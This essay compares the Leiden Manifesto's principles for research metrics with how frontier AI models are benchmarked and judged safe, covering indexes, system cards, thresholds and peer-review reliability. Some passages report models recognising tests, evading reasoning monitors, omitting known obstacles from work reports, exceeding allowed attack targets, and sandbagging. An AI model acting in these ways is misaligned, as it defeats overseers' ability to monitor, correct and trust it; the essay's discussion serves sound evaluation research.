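# Do the Leiden Manifesto's Principles for Research Evaluation Apply to Frontier AI Models and Their Safety Claims?

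## What is the Leiden Manifesto, and what was it written to stop?

The Leiden Manifesto is a list of ten principles for using numbers responsibly when judging research. Its authors are Diana Hicks, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology; Paul Wouters, Ludo Waltman and Sarah de Rijcke of the Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University; and Ismael Rafols, a science-policy researcher in Valencia. They published it as a comment in *Nature* in April 2015 because they thought universities and funders had begun to base decisions on indicators alone. An indicator is a number used as a sign of something nobody can measure directly, as citations are for a paper's influence.

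People now also judge frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) by numbers. They use test scores to rank the models' abilities and test results to support claims that a model is safe enough to use. The manifesto contains nothing about AI. Whether its principles fit either use depends on the reasons behind them, which come from what had happened to a few numbers in science.

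### From library tool to career yardstick

The journal impact factor, the best-known number in bibliometrics (the measurement of research through publications and citations), began as a tool for librarians. In 1975 Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information added statistics on journals, the Journal Citation Reports, to its Science Citation Index, a record of which papers cite which. The first edition drew on more than 4.2 million references from about 2,400 journals. Garfield wanted to help librarians decide what to buy (Larivière and Sugimoto, *The Journal Impact Factor*, 2018) and researchers decide where to publish. For example, a biologist with a mathematical paper could look up which biology journals had the closest links with mathematics. He hinted that the reports could also help in planning and evaluating science, but thought they offered "only a sketch" of that potential.

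The journal impact factor is the main figure in those reports. A journal's impact factor for 2016 is the number of citations made in 2016 to anything it published in 2014 and 2015, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. When Larivière and Sugimoto calculated this for the biology journal *Cell*, they counted 26,570 citations and 869 articles and reviews, which gives 30.575, compared with the official figure of 30.410.

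The top half of the fraction includes citations to editorials, letters and news items, but the bottom half leaves those items out. The result is therefore higher than the number of citations a typical paper in the journal gets, which is how most people read it. *Nature* publishes many such items, and Larivière and Sugimoto found 5,067 citations to them in the 2016 count. Spread over the journal's 1,784 articles and reviews, those citations add almost three points to an impact factor of about 40. Citations are also distributed very unevenly within a journal, so a few famous papers pull up the average, and the average is a poor guide to any one paper. Both flaws are tolerable when a librarian is choosing subscriptions, but they are more serious when a young biologist's job application depends on the figure.

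Before 2000, few people could misuse citation data on any scale, because the Science Citation Index came on CD-ROM and experts used it for specialist analyses. Hicks and Wouters (2015) describe in *The Leiden Manifesto for research metrics* how access then widened. The Web of Science, the database behind the impact factor, became widely accessible online in 2002, and two competitors, Scopus and Google Scholar, followed in 2004. Later products let administrators compare whole institutions, and Publish or Perish, a program released in 2007, analysed any individual's citations using Google Scholar data.

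By then there was also a number for individuals. The physicist Jorge Hirsch, who worked at the University of California, San Diego, had put forward the h-index in 2005. A scientist has index *h*, wrote Hirsch in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each and the rest have no more than *h* each. To compute it, sort the papers from most to least cited and go down the list until a paper's position exceeds its citations. Here are two invented researchers with six papers each:

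| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, researcher A | 50 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Citations, researcher B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In both rows the fourth paper has 5 citations, which is enough, and the fifth has 4, which is one too few. So both researchers have an h-index of 4, although A has 86 citations in total and B has 28. Hirsch saw this as a strength, since one or two big hits with many co-authors may not be representative of the individual. But A may have written one paper that changed the field, and the index would not show it. The index would also rise to 5 if one more person cited the fifth paper, even though the researcher had done nothing new.

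Hirsch suggested, with "large error bars", that a typical h-index might be about 10 to 12 for tenure at a major American research university and about 18 for a full professorship. He also checked the index against winners of the physics Nobel Prize over the previous twenty years. Of those he could identify reliably, 84% had an h-index of at least 30, though the values ranged from 22 to 79. This suggests the index is somewhat related to scientific achievement. But Hirsch cautioned that a single number gives only a rough approximation of a person, that fields differ (the highest value he found was 110 among physicists and 191 in the life sciences), and that committees should remember this when making decisions as serious as tenure.

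In 2015 the Leiden Manifesto reported that several universities were basing promotions on h-index thresholds and the number of articles in "high-impact" journals, and that some recruiters asked candidates for their h-index. Some universities in Scandinavia and China allocated research money or bonuses by formula, for example by giving a bonus for any paper in a journal with an impact factor above 15. The manifesto also said that supervisors everywhere were pressing doctoral students to publish in high-impact journals before they were ready. Universities themselves were ranked in global league tables such as the Shanghai Ranking, which Hicks and her co-authors thought relied on inaccurate data and arbitrary indicators. They concluded that evaluation "is now led by the data rather than by judgement".

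### A draft in Leiden

The people who build these indicators had known about the trouble for years. In September 2014 they met in Leiden for the 19th International Conference on Science and Technology Indicators, where one plenary session discussed standards. De Rijcke told the audience that the field's usual attitude, "We measure, you decide", was no longer acceptable, because indicators help to shape the institutions that use them and the people who supply them therefore carry some of the responsibility. De Rijcke (2014) summarised the talk this way in *The Leiden manifesto in the making*, a report of the session written with Rafols and Wouters.

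Many in the room thought that an approved list of indicators would be too constraining. Jonathan Adams, chief scientist at the research-technology company Digital Science, liked the idea of a joint statement but wanted it short and clear, because funders and senior university managers have no interest in technical details. Hicks then presented a first draft of general principles and proposed sending it to a journal like *Nature* or *Science*. This helps explain why the final text fills only three magazine pages and contains no formulas. The manifesto is named after the city of Leiden. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is a different document, about the use of AI in mathematical research.

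Hicks and Wouters concede that specialists already knew the ten principles. Garfield himself had stated some of them in print. But specialists were rarely present when an evaluator reported to a university's administrators, and a scientist who wanted to contest a bad evaluation had to search for the arguments in obscure, paywalled journals. The manifesto's stated aim was to help researchers "hold evaluators to account" and to let evaluators do the same with their indicators.

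### The ten principles

The wording in italics is that of the manifesto, and the examples are its own.

1. *Quantitative evaluation should support qualitative, expert assessment.* Expert assessment is judgement by people who know the subject and examine the work itself; when they are colleagues in the same field, it goes by the name of peer review. Numbers can help to correct the experts' biases, but the experts make the decision and answer for it.

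2. *Measure performance against the research missions of the institution, group or researcher.* Evaluators should state the goals at the start and pick indicators that relate to them. Research at the frontier of academic knowledge has a different purpose from research meant to solve a problem in society, and no single model of evaluation suits both.

3. *Protect excellence in locally relevant research.* The impact factor covers journals in a mostly English-language database, and the Spanish sociologists with many citations there have worked on abstract models or on data from the United States. Work on local labour law, family care for the elderly or the employment of immigrants appears in good Spanish-language journals, where the usual metrics miss it.

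4. *Keep data collection and analytical processes open, transparent and simple.* Evaluators should set clear rules before the research is complete, and nobody should accept a black box. In 2010 a public debate about an indicator that the Leiden centre itself used led to a change in how the centre calculated it.

5. *Allow those evaluated to verify data and analysis.* Researchers should be able to check that a database has credited them with the right publications. Accurate data cost time and money, and whoever runs the evaluation should budget for them.

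6. *Account for variation by field in publication and citation practices.* Top mathematics journals have impact factors of around 3 and top cell biology journals of around 30, so evaluators should adjust for field, preferably by percentiles. A group of European historians got a relatively low rating in a national assessment because they wrote books instead of articles in indexed journals; they happened to belong to a psychology department.

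7. *Base assessment of individual researchers on a qualitative judgement of their portfolio.* Evaluators should read the work. The h-index climbs with age even if a researcher publishes nothing new, and it depends on who is counting: some computer scientists score around 10 in the Web of Science and 20 to 30 in Google Scholar.

8. *Avoid misplaced concreteness and false precision.* Misplaced concreteness means treating an indicator as though it were the thing itself. Publishers of indicators should give error bars where they can and use several indicators together. The impact factor appeared with three decimals, to avoid ties, when the data justified only one.

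9. *Recognize the systemic effects of assessment and indicators.* An indicator creates incentives, and a single indicator invites people to game it. In the 1990s Australia funded university research largely by the number of papers, so that by 2000 one paper in a refereed journal brought in about 800 Australian dollars; the number of papers went up, but they appeared in less-cited journals.

10. *Scrutinize indicators regularly and update them.* The goals of research change, and a useful measure can stop being useful. Australia, having seen the effects of its simple formula, introduced a more complex assessment in 2010 with more weight on quality.

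### Two of the examples since 2015

The manifesto's complaint about decimals has held up well. In 2023 Clarivate, which now publishes the impact factor, cut it from three decimals to one. Clarivate's *JCR Reference Guide* (2023) gives the benefit as "Removes false precision", using a term from the manifesto's eighth principle. Clarivate's *A primer on ties in the JCR* (2023) includes a trial run on the 2021 figures for history journals. The 48 journals held 48 separate ranks with three decimals but only 27 with one, and 31 of them, nearly two thirds, then shared a rank with at least one other. Those journals had owed their exact place to digits that the manifesto considers meaningless.

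The Australian example is much shakier. It comes from the bibliometrician Linda Butler's 2003 article *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, which the manifesto cites. Butler reported that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index rose by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact fell from sixth place among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, redid the analysis with longer time series and found instead that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research increased. They could hardly find the decline even when they reconstructed Butler's data. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two accounts and asked how such a disagreement could arise.

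The dates also pose a problem. Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth place by 1993, but *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, a later article by Butler, places the first distribution of money by formula in the mid-1990s. The payments therefore can't have caused the fall, although the gap between Australia and the ninth-placed country kept widening afterwards. The formula also counted graduate students and research income, not only publications. Both sides agree that Australia's share of the world's papers grew, but this case can't show on its own that paying for papers made them worse, so a defence of the ninth principle needs better evidence.

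### A defence of numbers used with judgement

The manifesto tries to improve metrics rather than attack them, and its five authors make metrics for a living. Three of them worked at the Leiden centre, and Research Impact Canada's *The Leiden Manifesto for Research Metrics* points out that the same group runs the Leiden Ranking, a global university league table. Much of the manifesto's advice is about building better indicators by covering the literature in other languages, adjusting for the field, showing error bars, and letting people check the data.

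Hicks and Wouters see limits in expert judgment too. They argue that judging colleagues is hard, and that reviewers do it better with a range of information, some of which no individual expert could gather alone. The assessment that marked down the historians in the psychology department, for example, was a peer review. Hicks and Wouters want both quantitative and qualitative evidence, and say that each is "objective in its own way". They object when an evaluator relies on a number instead of making the decision, or when an institution starts to pursue the number for its own sake.

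Several other documents from the same period make similar recommendations. The oldest, the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA, 2013), grew out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers at a cell biology conference. It has a narrower scope, asking institutions to stop using journal-based metrics such as the impact factor to judge individual papers or scientists, or to decide on hiring, promotion and funding. In *The Metric Tide*, Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues (2015) reviewed the use of metrics in the United Kingdom, with Wouters on the steering group. They concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant" expert judgement, partly because individual metrics gave significantly different results from peer review when the team compared them on the country's 2014 national assessment. The *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022) turns such advice into commitments.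 Organisations that sign it can join a coalition known as CoARA, and they promise to base assessment primarily on qualitative judgement, to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, and to keep university rankings out of the assessment of researchers.

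## How are frontier AI models rated today?

The numbers used to rate a frontier AI model come from the company that built it, testing firms, government institutes and anonymous users, and they don't all measure the same thing. By contrast, most of the numbers used in research evaluation come from a few citation databases.

A rating compares models. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, does better than its predecessor on a set of science tasks. A safety claim is a statement that a model, used in a specified way, will not cause a specified harm above a specified level. One example is the claim that a public chatbot will not give an amateur serious help in making a pathogen. A certificate covers an organisation and its procedures. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it held one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate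 does not show how capable or dangerous a particular Anthropic model is.

A rating can also stay the same while the safety claim changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, whose safeguards are more permissive. Testing what the underlying model can do therefore can't settle whether either release is safe.

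### Benchmarks and indexes

The simplest rating is a score on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 99.9%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported a score of 62.7% under the benchmark's standard set-up, which is neutral and meant for every company's models. Both scores are correct, but OpenAI got 99.9% by adding its own software to manage the information the model keeps at hand.

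Because one benchmark covers so little, some evaluators combine several into a composite index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, brought out version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026 with these weights:

| Area | Benchmarks and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
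| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15% (10% for accuracy, 5% for not making things up), HLE-Diamond 10% |

If every benchmark is scored from 0 to 100, a 10-point gain on FrontierCode raises the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by 0.5. FrontierCode's graders judge whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Both the weights and the list of tests are choices about what matters. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model a score of 61. The same model scored 57 on version 5 of the index. The company had removed three tests, added two and revised three others. It had also moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or answers, which makes contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data) less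 likely.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, works differently. A statistical procedure estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, from all the results available. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes the formula for a mathematics index of this type. A model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

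1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. When *a* is 2, that extra unit gives 88%. The units have no natural meaning, so Epoch stretches the scale until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150. The benefit is that an evaluator can compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models took both.

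In September, Epoch's index and Artificial Analysis's index ranked different models first. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. That two-point lead is a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis's September test put Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which tied with GPT-5.6 Sol.

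### Votes, government tests and grades

Some ratings are based on people's preferences. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that a person will prefer the higher-rated model.

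Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports scores of about that size, for a test in which human graders judge interactive 3D scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1271. If the usual scale applies, graders would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time. Such votes suit questions of taste but are weaker evidence on questions of fact, because a voter who can't check an answer may choose one that is confident but wrong.

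A government institute's report is usually about one dangerous ability. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The break-in took five hours, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), and the institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what the model can do than of what a criminal could do with the public version against a company that defends its network.

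Public trackers of AI safety measure how often models misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of test runs in which each model cheated on its task. Other scorecards rate companies. For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, collects evidence on each developer's safety practices, and a panel of outside experts uses it to give each one a letter grade. No company got better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The experts judge a whole file of evidence, much as the Leiden Manifesto recommends for researchers, but they rate the developer and not the model.

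### What developers publish

Much of what outsiders know about a model's dangers comes from the company that sells it. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, can be long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on the company's danger thresholds begins on page 71. Earlier pages cover jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), health advice, invented facts, deception of users, and how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. The card also includes results from outside testers, among them the UK institute and the non-profit Apollo Research.

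A risk report has a wider scope. In it, the developer argues for an estimate of how much danger remains across its models with safeguards in place. The estimate may be a word such as "low" instead of a number. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could refer back to it a month later.

One result for GPT-6 Astra shows why a test score alone does not establish safety. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, went beyond that target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The difference between the models is clear, but six days after the launch OpenAI added a note to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings",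 and told readers to consider the results together with signs that the model could recognise tests.

### From a score to a decision

Developers use capability thresholds to connect test results to decisions. A threshold is an ability that the company's safety policy defines in advance as dangerous enough to call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

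GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown software flaws during testing. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company slowed the release as a result. OpenAI later released the model with restrictions. A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm, because it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to cause it.

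People at the company, however, still decide whether a model's scores mean it has crossed a threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". For Mythos 5.2, the company ran an exercise in which experts worked on biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

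He disagrees with Anthropic on a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The independent evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was making such research about 1.9 times as fast inside Anthropic, but Anthropic did not count the threshold as met in the system card. On November 10, the day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. No new test score came out in between. An outsider with only the published scores probably could not have predicted either decision.

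### One release: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects. The company's evidence included Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, on which Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI, the seller, produced this figure to show that the new model was better value.

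Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, confirmed the same day that the model had improved. Astra gained five points on its index, which put it second to Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Astra came first in the index's test of scientific research tasks and second to Fable on hard physics problems.

OpenAI published safety ratings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released alongside GPT-6.2. It rated both new models, Astra and Sol, Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra, but not Sol, High in AI self-improvement, a level that none of its earlier public models had reached. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of the new biology tests, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results that OpenAI collected from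 seven academics, so the answers are very unlikely to be in the training data. However, the sample is small, and OpenAI called the test exploratory.

OpenAI's summary of the card also contains bad news, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves). It was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. On most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), it did about as well as its predecessor. This doesn't reassure Mowshowitz, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models get better at noticing them.

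The ratings led to restrictions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) describes stricter cyber safeguards that OpenAI said may affect some legitimate security testing. The UK institute's network test came two weeks after the release, and the institute took the result as support for the Critical rating. The test usefully confirms how dangerous the underlying model is. But because the testers had turned the safeguards off, it provides no evidence that the restrictions work, and the claim that the public version is safe enough depends on them.

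### The catalogue of faults

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted their criticisms of benchmarks into nine linked issues. Some concern how well benchmarks are built, such as biased or poorly documented data, contamination, and differences between models that are too small to tell from noise. Others concern construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The summary in the Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) adds that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they are supposed to measure, and that tests of "fairness" or "bias" may give a false sense of certainty. Commercial pressure makes this worse, since a company that uses a benchmark to impress customers has little reason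 to criticise it.

The review also covers two problems specific to safety. One is "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. The other is "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Developers can do this because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. The effect of each problem depends on how a score is used. In a ranking, a developer gains from a high score, and the usual worry is that contamination has inflated it. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score. Contamination then makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution, but sandbagging can hide a real danger.

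The review can't be used to estimate how common these faults are. Its team started from well-cited critical papers, followed their references and citations to others, and left out papers that merely propose a new benchmark. That is a sensible way to find every kind of complaint, but it gives little evidence of how many benchmarks deserve them. The review also deals mainly with tests that run without human participants, so its findings may not apply to users' votes or expert panels. Eriksson and colleagues also argue that benchmarks shape AI as well as describing it, because developers train and adjust their models with the scores in mind. The indicator-makers who met in Leiden in 2014 would have recognised this argument.

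### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists many of the same complaints in an essay on machine learning benchmarks and concedes that "All of this is true." But he says benchmarks have still driven the field forward. ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, supported improvements for nearly a decade and was central to the advances in image recognition of the 2010s. Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. This argument is weak on its own, because the field might have advanced as fast some other way, and Hardt himself calls it an observation in hindsight and not a scientific lesson.

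Hardt's better evidence concerns rankings. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny pictures, as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. The scores themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are good for ranking models but poor for measuring their absolute performance.

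He is less confident about current models. They train on huge collections of web text, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, familiar from voting theory. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three, and an evaluator ranks them by their average place. A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. If the evaluator then adds two weak models that come last on the first two tests but beat A, though not B, on the third, A's average place falls to 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. An index that averages scores instead of places avoids this problem, but it still depends on someone's choice of weights. As models become more capable than the people who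 grade them, evaluators also want to use other models as judges, and these are biased in their own favour.

Hardt's argument is about ranking, and he doesn't extend it to safety. Even the strongest version wouldn't support a safety claim, because such a claim depends on a model's absolute score, and the ImageNet scores didn't carry over. Suppose one model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test and another refuses 97%. The ImageNet evidence gives some reason to expect the first to refuse more often elsewhere too, but no reason to expect it to refuse 99% of the time.

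## How can one tell whether a principle transfers?

We should ask how well the Leiden Manifesto's principles have worked for research before asking whether they suit AI models. Many institutions have adopted them, at least on paper. According to the blog on the Leiden Manifesto website (2024), the University of Glasgow aligned its policy on indicators with the manifesto in 2019. In 2022 KU Leuven, a Belgian university, called the manifesto one of the most useful standards for checking how people use metrics. The European Commission also built on it in 2021, when it proposed the kind of agreement that organisations now sign to join CoARA. In *The rise of responsible metrics as a professional reform movement*, Rushforth and Hammarfelt (2023) call the manifesto a "relatively effective intervention" compared with earlier efforts by specialists, and think its short format is part of the reason.

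All this shows that people have read the manifesto, but not that they now evaluate researchers better. The people who wrote the manifesto run the blog, so it's a poor place to look for universities that ignored it. Showing an effect on practice would require comparing hiring or promotion decisions before and after a university adopted the principles, and none of these sources does that.

Utrecht University decided to stop using impact factors and the h-index, going further than the manifesto, which keeps indicators in a supporting role. More than 170 Dutch scientists then asked universities to reconsider. According to Research Professional News' *Open letter highlights potential negative effects of abandoning journal impact factor*, they complained that "it is no longer clear what they are being assessed on". The complaint is fair, because a researcher can check a bad number more easily than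 a committee's impression.

### The Liverpool redundancies

The best-known test of the principles came in early 2021, when the University of Liverpool planned to cut 47 jobs in its Faculty of Health and Life Sciences. Four of the manifesto's five authors (all but Hicks) wrote to the vice-chancellor. They had heard that the university was using two numbers to choose whose jobs were at risk. The first was average research income over five years, compared with that of staff of the same rank at other leading British universities. Professors and senior lecturers were at risk below the 25th percentile, and lecturers below the 20th. The second was a field-adjusted citation score with a threshold of 2, or twice the citations of a typical researcher, so someone with 1.8 times the typical number would apparently have been at risk.

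The letter, on the Leiden Manifesto (2021) website, names six principles that the plan would break. Numbers were apparently replacing expert judgement (principle 1), and they covered only a small part of what lecturers and professors do (principles 2 and 7). Staff had not been given basic information about how the citation score worked or a chance to check their data (principles 4 and 5). The score was statistically unreliable for anyone with fewer than about 50 to 100 publications, which includes most individuals (principle 8).

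Liverpool had signed DORA and recommended the manifesto on its website as a useful resource. Times Higher Education's *Global metrics experts attack Liverpool redundancy criteria* (2021) quotes a spokeswoman who said the university had considered its measures carefully, "in line with relevant codes of practice". Her claim had some basis, because the university compared people within their own discipline, in line with the sixth principle.

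By May the university had reduced the number of redundancies and revised its criteria, according to Times Higher Education's *Liverpool union members to strike during end-of-year exams* (2021). In October it withdrew the last compulsory redundancies, as the magazine's *Liverpool strikes off as compulsory redundancies averted* (2021) reported. By then there had also been strikes and an international boycott, so nobody can tell how much the letter contributed. The principles let the critics state precisely what was wrong with the plan, but the university's public support for those principles had not stopped it from drawing up the plan. That is a reason to give little weight to any organisation's endorsement of good principles, including an AI developer's.

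### The case for metrics

Some critics think the reformers expect too much of expert judgement. *In defense of quantitative metrics in researcher assessments*, by Ioannidis and Maniadis, agrees that institutions should abandon the impact factor but defends better metrics on economic grounds. A careful expert assessment of a candidate is of little use to anyone except the university that paid for it. A good citation database is expensive to build, but other universities can then use it at almost no cost. A rich university can afford both, but a poor one may have no local expert in the candidate's subject and may struggle to persuade outsiders to help. In a corrupt department, the head's friends may be the ones chosen as experts.

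They also argue that reviewers' time is already scarce, and AI conferences have started to ration it. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) notes that since October 2026 ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language technology conferences, has limited each author to 20 submissions, with at most 5 as first author.

Replacing expert reviewers with a formula would save little money unless universities also stopped choosing and polishing what they submit. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, puts the cost of the UK's latest national research assessment at £471 million, or about £7,000 per researcher. Only £24 million of that, about 5%, went on expert review. The previous round, in 2014, cost £246 million. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, report that universities spent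 £212 million of this on preparing their submissions.

The reformers replied to similar criticism from bibliometricians. In *Research Assessment, Scientometrics, and Qualitative v. Quantitative Measures*, Balboa, Gadd and colleagues (2024), writing with CoARA's steering board, say critics overlook that CoARA's commitment allows indicators to support peer review, even though it makes peer review central. They accept metrics for describing countries or whole universities, but object to using them alone to decide who gets a job or a grant. They also cite the manifesto's ninth principle, on incentives. Once rewards depend on a country's or university's citation figures, those figures tend to appear in promotion criteria too.

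This is a good answer only where a university has competent and honest experts. At universities that lack them, Ioannidis and Maniadis have the better argument. Balboa and colleagues also prefer peer review because researchers control it, whereas companies own the main citation databases. That objection is weaker now that OpenAlex, a free database, publishes its source code.

### How far do reviewers agree?

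The manifesto's first principle puts experts in charge, so their reliability matters a lot. Some of the best evidence on this comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one.

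| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (in 2021, including 118 that authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row follows from the acceptance rate. If each committee accepts a share *p* of papers at random, they will disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. In 2021 the rate was 22.7%, and 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 is 35.1%. So the committees did better than chance, but not hugely. When one committee accepted a paper in 2021, the other rejected it about half the time. Rejections were more consistent, since the other committee accepted only 15% of rejected papers.

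Many of the splits were close calls, and counting borderline verdicts as agreement lowers the 2021 figure from 23.0% to 16.0%. Agreement was much worse on which papers deserved special presentation. The committees chose 29 and 25, with only 3 in common. The ethics result is more worrying for anyone who wants experts to spot rare dangers. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with only 3 in common. Chance alone would produce less than one match on average, so the reviewers were not guessing, but most of the papers that worried one committee did not worry the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so clearer instructions might help.

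Cortes and Lawrence studied why reviewers' scores disagreed in 2014. Their statistical model splits each score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, how harsh or generous the reviewer generally is, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After differences in harshness were removed, the variance was 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the remaining variation was subjective.

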